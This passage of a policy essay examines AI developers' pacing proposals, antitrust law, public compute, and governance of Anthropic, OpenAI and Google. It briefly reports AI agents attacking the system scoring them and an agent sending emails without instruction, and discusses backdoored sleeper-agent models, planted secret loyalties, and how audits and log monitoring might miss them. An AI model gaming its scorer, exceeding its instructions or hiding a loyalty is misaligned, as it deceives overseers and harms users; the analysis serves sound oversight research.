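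Several experts suggested using business review letters. A company that plans to cooperate with a rival can describe the plan to the Justice Department's antitrust division and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department investigates and replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declines to say. It then publishes the request and the answer. In 2014, for example, it cleared a platform on which companies would share reports of cyberattacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues similar advisory opinions.

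A letter can take months, though during the pandemic the department promised to answer urgent requests within a week. It also covers only future conduct, so it would not have protected anything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done together before September. It does not bind anyone outside the department, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. A favorable letter would not have stopped the Buist plaintiffs, though it might have helped the companies' defense.

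The agencies could also say in general terms which kinds of cooperation they accept. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argued in its submission that the agencies should ask whether cooperation is likely to hurt consumers, for example by suppressing innovation, which a cap on progress would do deliberately.

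### Fear of AI or fear of competition?

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) that the companies are afraid of each other. Customers can switch chatbots easily, he says, so a company that pauses development to earn back what it spent on one model soon loses customers to a competitor's newer model. He thinks the companies could escape this only by promising not to compete, which would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models. In his view, fear of superintelligence gives them a way to ask Washington for help with both problems.

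Even executives with no fear of AI would welcome an agreement to slow down, because it would save their companies money. In Amodei's illustrative figures, a leading company spends $50 billion a year on training. If three such companies each cut that by a fifth, each would save $10 billion without losing ground to the other two.

Other critics point to the companies' interests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, notes that spending billions on a race may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf's main objection,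 which would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere, is to letting the industry regulate itself.

There is good evidence that the fear is real. The July attack on other companies' computers did happen, and Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, long before he had a company to protect. Anthropic also promised its outside evaluators the right to publish their findings, which would be an odd offer if it wanted only a quiet agreement to compete less.

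A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would also help the companies chasing them. If the leaders moved at half speed and a follower six months behind kept going at full speed, the follower would catch up in a year, or later if it depended on copying the leaders. A company that only wanted to keep competitors out would not choose such a slowdown unless it expected somebody else to hold the followers back. Amodei does want stricter export controls to hold back the Chinese followers.

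Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be both sincere and strategically useful to the leading developers. That seems the most likely explanation, so Amodei's sincerity can't settle whether the agreement would be good. The terms matter more, especially who sets the pace, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the companies spend their savings on safety.

### Anthropic's speed limit

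Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic is taking by itself. The fourth of the five principles is a speed limit on AI that builds AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

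Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. If its researchers must wait 14 days before using each one, they have the newest model for 76 of every 90 days. With a 60-day wait, they have it for only 30. With a 90-day wait, they never have it, and must build each model with the help of the model two versions earlier.

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost it much. A company can delay on its own, or a law can impose a delay, without any agreement between rivals, so neither raises the problem under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

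### Could a limit on ability be measured?

An agreement can set a waiting period in days, but a cap on ability requires a way to score models. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, or fragment of text. If *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

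perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has practical advantages for this purpose. It falls smoothly as developers use more compute in pre-training, so they can estimate before an expensive training run whether the model would cross the limit. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 research that established this pattern. Inspectors could also measure perplexity quickly on text that no model had seen.

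Perplexity would still be a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable. Two models can predict text equally well even when one of them, after months of reinforcement learning, can work alone for a day on a piece of software. Perplexity does not capture that difference, or the effect of running a thousand copies as a team.

A perplexity limit would also be easy to game. Post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company could make its system look weaker by submitting the finished product instead of the pre-trained model. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, too. A model with a perplexity of 8 on four-character tokens is slightly worse at predicting text than one with a perplexity of 12 on five-character tokens. Inspectors could correct for that by measuring prediction per character, but it would be harder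 to find out what a company had done to a model before submitting it.

The limit could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, since a company that had reached the floor could keep improving its model that way. This could make AI less safe, because a model trained to get high scores may attack the system that scores it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. A limit on total training compute would cover both kinds of training, but not improvements in method.

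Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a model's abilities exceed people's. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, but they could do very little office work. Somebody would have to decide what level of perplexity was dangerous and revise that threshold whenever post-training improved.

A numerical limit would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also show a court exactly what the companies had agreed to hold back. Researchers at rival developers could probably work together on a better measure without much legal risk. But if their companies then promised one another not to exceed a certain score, they would need a law or an exemption to protect them.

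## Can competition law and public computing widen the field?

The Sherman Act makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together, but it does little about the power each of them already has. Section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market, but courts seldom call a company a monopolist if it makes less than half of the sales, so three companies with a third each would mostly be out of reach. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about personal data, since companies throughout the industry deny people access to it and antitrust corrects only the abuses of a monopoly.

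*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) therefore proposes rules that would apply before anyone had proved an abuse. It borrows most of them from the law on railroads, telephones and electricity, and also proposes computing services run by the government or by cooperatives. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), from Georgetown University, sets three narrower goals: more competition among companies that rent out compute, fairer conditions for smaller developers, and open channels for reaching customers. Goldstein and Salib think the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now", even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly.

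### What a lawsuit can't easily reach

Suppose a cloud company also sells its own AI model. Serving one customer costs the company $50 in computing and $10 in other expenses, and it charges the customer $75. It rents the same amount of computing to a smaller developer for $80. With $10 in other expenses, the smaller developer has to charge at least $90 to break even, so it loses the customer even if its model is just as good.

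Rival internet providers accused AT&T of a price squeeze, meaning that it charged them too much for wholesale access for them to match its retail prices and still make a profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, so it didn't have to leave them a profit margin. The Court has also been skeptical that the owner of an essential facility must share it with competitors.

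Selling below cost to drive out a rival is also hard to challenge in court, because the plaintiff has to show that the company would probably earn back its losses later. AI developers have lost money for years while competing for customers, so a court would struggle to tell an illegal price from an ordinary investment. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the companies with the best evidence may not want to sue a supplier they depend on.

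### Mergers and partnerships

Merger review works better because an agency can ask a court to stop a deal before it closes. If two of three equal companies merged, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, more than twenty times the increase at which the Justice Department may presume harm. The companies' best defense would be that one of them was about to fail and had no other suitable buyer, which could well be true in a bust.

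Partnerships between cloud companies and developers are harder to judge. The AI Now Institute describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue and large commitments to buy Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Google also competes with it. In February 2026 Amazon also joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, making Amazon an investor in two of the three leading developers.

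Regulators have studied these deals but left them in place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 that described risks such as developers becoming locked in to one cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. It had already declined to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

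A company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Character.AI continued as a separate company without them.

*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes limits on supplier deals and closer scrutiny of mergers between companies at different layers. An agency could, for example, bar a cloud company from owning shares in two competing developers. This would help keep the three leaders independent of one another. But it could also make it harder for a fourth to join them, since OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders partly with money from cloud companies.

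### Separating the cloud from the models

The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods they had a stake in. Without this rule, a railroad that owned a coal mine could have charged other mines more or made them wait. Narechania and Sitaraman want a similar rule to keep cloud companies out of model development. It would be simpler to enforce than a ban on favoritism, because an official would only have to check which businesses a company was in.

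The wording of an AI rule would matter a great deal. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that the Hepburn Act let a railroad carry coal from a separate mining company whose shares it owned. An AI rule that also exempted shareholdings would not affect Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

Google would have to choose between its cloud business and Google DeepMind, or split them into separate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could then rent from a Google cloud that no longer competed with them. Google DeepMind would probably remain a leading developer. At the end of 2025, Google used about half of its 5 million H100-equivalents itself, which was more than any developer was using, though search and YouTube need some of that capacity. The market would still have three leading developers, but each would have a fairer choice of suppliers.

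A strict rule could also reduce the supply of compute. SpaceXAI would have to stop renting a data center to Anthropic or give up developing models. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to the largest cloud companies.

European regulators have taken milder steps. A British inquiry concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended that the country's competition authority consider using its new powers over Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to bring the same two companies' cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. From January 2027, another EU law will ban fees for switching cloud providers.

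### Equal terms for rivals

A duty of equal treatment lets a company stay in several businesses but requires it to serve competitors on the same terms as its own products. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply this duty to chips, cloud services and models, and would require companies to publish their prices. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a similar duty for models that developers offer to other businesses, based on the net neutrality rules for internet providers.

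If all AI developers used a common API, customers could change models more cheaply, and application companies would gain the most. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research in which closed models took about 96 percent of revenue, and attributes this to the cost of switching. When OpenAI changed how software connected to GPT-3.5, the developers of hundreds of applications faced expensive rewrites.

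A duty of equal treatment is hard to enforce. An inspector would have to find out whether Anthropic's own coding tool gets faster answers or earlier access to new models than a competitor's tool. The duty also covers only what a company sells. A developer that had to offer its best model to every competitor might decide to use it only in-house, unless the law forbade that too.

A government can go further and make a company share its inventions. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its more than 7,800 existing patents for free. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation rose by 15 percent in fields outside telecommunications, and the settlement helped start the American semiconductor industry. AT&T had invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of hurting its telephone business.

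But AT&T kept its telephone monopoly for almost 30 more years. Free licenses helped people in other industries much more than they helped AT&T's potential competitors. Sharing AI methods could have the same result, because a newcomer would still need the chips. Sharing the weights of the best models would do more for competition, but it would also give criminals and foreign governments access to them.

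### Phones and personal agents

An AI assistant that rearranges a meeting may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that agents therefore need permission both to read users' data on large platforms and to act there. Google's agent can have that access on an Android phone because Google controls the software. The AI Now Institute calls such control over how products reach customers "ecosystem power". Colville, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, warns that it could make a few companies gatekeepers for personal agents. These companies could charge merchants high commissions, or use what they know about each buyer to set prices.

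The EU has gone furthest in opening this layer. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) explains that on July 16, 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services use. Google must open six to any app, including access to the microphone, the camera and what is on the screen. It may require certification for the other five, such as operating apps through simulated taps. Google has appealed, but its draft terms are due on February 1, 2027.

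OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to benefit most, because they have capable agents but no phone operating system. The order could stop Google from turning its control of Android into a lead in agents, and it might help a small company that builds an assistant on an open-weight model. It does not reduce the cost of training a frontier model.

Opening phones also gives more companies access to private information. Bologa cites a researcher whose ChatGPT agent sent emails from their account after they told it only to "continue". Users may not be able to judge which assistants are secure, and the six most open features don't require certification.

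The EU law is also incomplete. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, the Digital Markets Act covers phone operating systems and cloud services but not AI models as such. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules written without AI in mind could soon be out of date. The July order shows that officials can adapt the rules when a company already controls a phone system. They would find it harder to apply the law to a new company whose agent became dominant without controlling a phone system.

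In the United States, similar disputes have gone to court. Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its users, and argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute suggests that regulators require platforms like Amazon to admit all agents on equal terms, with a neutral body to certify that the agents are secure. The institute would apply the same rules to the agent companies.

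### Price caps and the case for waiting

Governments have long set prices for electricity and telephone service. The earlier Cournot example shows how a price cap could go wrong in AI. In that example, three companies each have a fixed cost of 300, charge 40 and make a profit of 100. If a regulator caps the price at 30, buyers want 70 units instead of 60, but each company loses 67. One leaves, and the remaining two make 50 each, so buyers pay less but the market has one fewer competitor. A cap of 36 would leave all three in business, so the regulator would need to know the companies' costs quite accurately.

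AI companies also choose how much to spend on research, and price rules that lowered their profits would give them less reason to spend. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect that such rules could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. They think rules on quality would be even worse, because even leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, so a regulator setting standards for one protected company would be guessing. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and see which ones succeed.

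Goldstein and Salib rely on research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025. A company with no competitors has little reason to innovate, but a company whose inventions rivals can copy immediately can't earn back what it spends. Innovation is highest between these extremes. Goldstein and Salib suggest that about four leading companies, with followers a few months behind, may be close to the best arrangement.

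Corrigan cites the same pattern but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should start acting now because the market is becoming less competitive. The research shows that a best level of competition may exist, but not whether AI is above or below it. For now, rapid progress and falling prices support Goldstein and Salib's view. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting is also risky, because an industry that has had time to grow powerful can block rules that later prove necessary.

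### Does innovation answer the worry about power?

Competition law mostly doesn't address the power of AI companies, because a company can cut its prices every year and still become indispensable to the government. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, the AI companies have thin profit margins but immense power. Goldstein and Salib write that antimonopoly rules "are not the right tool for addressing the most important threats". They favor more public control over AI companies' decisions, through regulation and taxes.

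Goldstein and Salib's case for innovation also depends on faster progress being good. If superintelligence arrives before anyone can make it safe or governments have adapted to it, some of that innovation is harmful. They say they are very sympathetic to this concern but treat it as separate from market power.

American courts have the same difficulty. The politicians who passed the Sherman Act feared the trusts' political influence as well as their prices. But since the late 1970s, courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by effects on prices, output, quality and innovation. A plaintiff who proved only that a merger would give a company too much influence over Congress would probably lose.

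Competition rules can still affect political power indirectly. If two of the three leading developers merged, the new company might charge less and invent more than either did before, but the Pentagon would have one fewer supplier, and the public would have one fewer company able to expose abuses. That is a good reason to block such a merger even if prices would fall.

### Public compute

Governments can also provide computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman hope a public cloud would give researchers and small companies an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and put some downward pressure on those companies' prices. Such projects exist, but their budgets are tiny compared with what the leading companies spend.

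In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. Europe's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, roughly 2 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Climate scientists, physicists and others also use JUPITER. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon together expected to spend over $300 billion on data centers in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute.

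Machines of this size are still useful for training small models or testing large ones. But a public cloud can support the companies it is supposed to compete with. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that the American plan would let the government rent computing from commercial clouds, which would send public money to those companies.

Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that public compute and open weights each fail without the other. When only a few companies own enough chips, they decide who can run and inspect even open models. If the best models are closed, the agency that rations access to them becomes the new gatekeeper, even when the chips are public. Lovén suggests connecting the two, for example by attaching open-weight conditions to public computing.

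Lovén also thinks that doing only half could be worse than doing nothing. That seems too strong, since a hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented chips is already less dependent on OpenAI. But he is right that open weights don't reduce the power of companies that own data centers. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of MongoDB, an open-source database. In 2019 Amazon launched its own cloud service based on MongoDB and profited from other people's work. Amazon could do the same with any open model.

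### A publicly built model

A government could also pay for a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released a model called Apertus and published its weights, training data and methods. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was well behind the leading models.

A public developer could do better if it accepted a delay. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. For about $500 million in computing, plus the cost of staff and experiments, a public developer could match a model that had cost $4 billion to train two years earlier. A model two years behind might serve schools and tax offices well, but it would do little to restrain the leaders, especially if automated research made each year's progress much larger.

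Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public laboratory could compete with the leading AI companies. Companies have reportedly offered engineers as much as $100 million, and a government that paid for the same people and chips might only displace private investment. They would support a public laboratory that pursued a goal companies neglect, which seems the more sensible use of public money. Possible examples are developing medicines for poor countries and building tools to check other AI systems.

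Ownership also matters, because a president could misuse a state laboratory's models. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a cooperative research cloud jointly owned by universities, nonprofits and the government. They also imagine users owning and governing a model. Goldstein and Salib object that AI companies currently have no profits to share, but a cooperative could still give its members votes.

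### Can antitrust act in time?

The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. It won in August 2024, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. By then people were using chatbots to find information. Suarez and Berger recount in *Agentic AI* that the department asked for remedies that covered generative AI too, but that the judge sounded skeptical at the hearings. He eventually barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant and ordered it to share some search data, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Google has appealed.

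In the model by Chan and colleagues, AI research reaches ten times its normal pace in about 17 months. A lawsuit filed at the start would probably still be far from trial. Rules already in place can work faster. The European Commission began its Android proceedings in January 2026 and issued the order in July. But the Commission had proposed the underlying law, the Digital Markets Act, in December 2020, and the first large platforms did not have to comply until March 2024. Congress has no comparable law to build on.

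Blocking a merger is the quickest of these remedies because the companies have to wait to merge while a court decides. Courts can also issue temporary orders in other cases, though judges are reluctant to reorganize a company before a trial. If AI progress speeds up sharply, governments will have to rely mainly on existing laws.

### Would a breakup speed up the race?

Whether breaking up AI companies would intensify the race depends on how the government divides them. Splitting OpenAI in two would add a developer, and in Gan's model a fourth developer makes the race much more intense. Separating Google's cloud business from Google DeepMind would leave the number of developers unchanged.

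A court that divided an AI developer could give each successor a full copy of its best model, whereas Standard Oil's successors each got only some of the refineries. Splitting OpenAI in two this way would immediately create two leading companies. Each would have only half the staff and chips, which would slow its research, but each would also face a rival with the same knowledge and a strong incentive to get ahead. Thieves would have a second copy of the weights to target.

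Rules that gave newcomers cheaper chips or the leaders' methods could also intensify the race by helping more developers reach the front. Opening phones to rival assistants would intensify it much less, because a company can offer a useful assistant without training a frontier model. Blocking mergers would add no developers, but it would prevent the three from merging into two, and in Gan's model that merger would make a catastrophe less likely.

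## What checks would limit the companies' power?

Blocking a merger can keep three leading developers from becoming two, but it doesn't limit what each does with its AI. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that both need checks. He and others have proposed rules for how the companies train, use, sell and own their systems. Most of these rules work only if outsiders can find out what happens inside the companies.

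### Must a company sell what it uses?

Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model that they use internally. A company could still build the world's best model, but it couldn't be the only one using it. An outside inspector would compare the models on sale with those running on the company's computers. A good first step is to check what the company's chips are doing, because a company that can't account for a tenth of them may be hiding a model.

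The rule sets no price or quantity, so a company could obey it and still keep most of the benefit. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million top researchers. It could keep 99 percent of its compute for its own use and sell the rest, enough to run about 20,000, at a price few could pay. The company would also need time to test a model before selling it, and during a rapid acceleration in AI progress, even a month's delay could give it a large advantage.

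Cotra's rule also conflicts with withholding dangerous models from the public. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for months before the public got a comparable model. Meanwhile, selected partners used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone, including criminals, or stop using it for repairs.

Forethought would instead share each ability as widely as is safe. Nearly everyone could have AI that is good at strategy, while hacking abilities would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Auditors and the company's staff would get the AI that does AI research, and several government bodies would oversee weapons design. This seems better than Cotra's rule, because no single group would have sole access to an ability and the dangerous ones would not go to everybody. But somebody has to choose the recipients,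 and the White House has already begun choosing who may use new models. Forethought wants legislators from all the major parties to have access too, so that a president could not reserve it for his allies.

### Equal AI in a dispute with the government

Amodei proposes that any person or organization facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He suggests basing this right on administrative law, due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer. If a tax agency used a frontier model to search ten years of a restaurant's records, the owner could use an equally good model to respond to the agency. A judge would have to find out which model the agency had used, and that would be difficult if the model was classified.

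Even when both sides have equally capable models, one side can have a large advantage if it can afford to run more copies for longer. The agency might run a thousand copies for a week, while the owner could afford to run only one for an afternoon. Courts could pay for the owner to run more, as they pay for defense lawyers, but they would need a budget for it.

The right would restrain governments much more than AI companies, which would gain customers from it. Someone suing Anthropic could use only a model she could buy, while the company could use its best unreleased one. The right would become a real check on AI developers if it also covered disputes with them.

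### Whom should a model obey?

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that made it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. If an executive told such a model to spy on a senator, every copy would refuse, as many human employees would now.

Forethought wants several independent groups to test each model by trying to talk it into helping with a coup. It also wants developers to publish their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave.

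But the law has gaps. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers say these would hurt productivity. No law forbids planting a secret loyalty in the next generation of AI, so the system will do it if told to. Forethought would therefore add a specific rule against helping anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security.

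A law-abiding model also needs a rule for cases where a president and a court disagree about what the law is. Amodei suggests making autonomous weapons subject to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, and possibly giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. In China, requiring models to obey the law would not spread power, because they would then be obeying the Party.

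### Searching for hidden loyalties

A model can obey the law in every test and still secretly serve someone. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a secret trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. An auditor who only talks to a model is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a billion of them would cover one in ten million.

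Auditors do better when they can see how a developer made the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Forethought wants auditors to have the model, its training data and, ideally, the training code with its full history of changes. Even with all of this, auditors might miss a loyalty designed by an AI much more capable than their own.

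Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store it in several safe places. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an inspector can confirm that the model running in a ministry is the one the auditors examined. But the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

Several audits are much better than one if they use different methods. If each audit has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, four independent audits would all miss it about 6 percent of the time, while four with the same blind spot would all miss it 50 percent of the time.

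Companies may refuse to show outsiders their code. In that case, Forethought suggests giving an internal team full access and outside auditors less. But the internal team would be of little use if the chief executive had ordered that the AI be made loyal to him, because its members would work for him.

### Recording how insiders use AI

Forethought also wants developers to log how their own staff use AI, along with each user's job, and to review the logs for suspicious patterns. A single request is often not enough to show misuse, since someone looking for flaws in a bank's software may intend to fix them. Researchers sometimes need versions of a model without safeguards, and a company could require several people to approve the use of these versions.

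People could read only a tiny part of such logs. If 2 million automated researchers each wrote 50 pages a day, a hundred reviewers reading 200 pages each would cover one page in 5,000. AI would have to do most of the reading, and a model built by the same company might share the hidden loyalty. A rival's model would be less likely to share it, but few companies would let a rival's model read their research.

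Senior executives are the hardest people to monitor because they can order others to turn the monitoring off. Forethought says security has to work even against them. One way to do this would be to send an encrypted copy of the logs to an outside body immediately. Nobody at the company could delete that copy, and a court could order it opened.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Audits and logs are of little use unless someone has the authority to act on them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. But this legal form doesn't make them answer to the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company therefore created a trust with five seats for people who have no financial interest in Anthropic.

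Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | No |
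| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share gains votes as Anthropic issues more Class A stock. If investors have *A* votes, the founders' share has

*A* × 0.501/0.499.

If Anthropic has a billion Class A shares, its founders have about 1.004 billion votes. A majority of the founders decides how to cast them, so four people can control the outcome. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

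The trust can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. But for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees decide, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. If the employees sided with the founders, the trust would be sure of only three seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

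The trust's appointees have rarely held a majority on the board. According to *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, they first did so on April 14, 2026. One of them resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The seat was still empty in late October, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the company's charter at the time, Dario Amodei could normally break a tie.

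The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before its release, and Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

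It is also unclear how shareholders could get rid of the trust. An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. loops found no such power in the charter but suspected that the trust's own agreement contained one. That agreement was not public when loops wrote in early October, and two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. Publishing the agreement would do Anthropic little harm and would let outsiders judge how strong the trust is.

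The trust would matter more if most of the founders left, because their special share would then disappear. The board would also split into three groups elected in different years, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### What can OpenAI's foundation stop?

On paper, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. The foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint and remove every director. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

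The foundation is less independent than these powers suggest, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two AI safety experts are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, is not on the company's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends its meetings without a vote. Ordinarily, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

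Stopping a release does not stop executives from using the model inside the company. To prevent a takeover, the committee would also need power over internal use.

Google, the third leader, has no comparable trust or foundation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

### How the safeguards have worked

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had fired him soon left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Fortune (June 2026) described a paper arguing that boards like this can harm both investors and the mission they are meant to protect.

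Altman's return also shows how much a company's staff matter. If AI did most of the work, the threat of a mass resignation would no longer save a chief executive fired by the board. But firing him would accomplish little if the AI systems kept following his orders. The systems would have to follow the board's decisions over his, and somebody would have to test that they did.

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Its board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, so if any trustee objected, the objection didn't prevent the change. This is weak evidence of what the trust could do now, because its appointees were not yet a majority of the board. It is better evidence of the weakness of voluntary promises, since a company can drop one just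 when it becomes hard to keep.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers cited the February decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

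Anthropic's prospectus partly supports the charge. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company plans mainly to have AI improve AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. It also says it won't slow down alone. But it has since delayed its next model on its own, so its position is less fixed than the prospectus suggests.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares the day after the statement. Even investors who agreed with it could not have used their shares to replace the board against the founders' wishes.

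### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws that apply mainly to the largest AI developers, and Anthropic supported all three. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements cover developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

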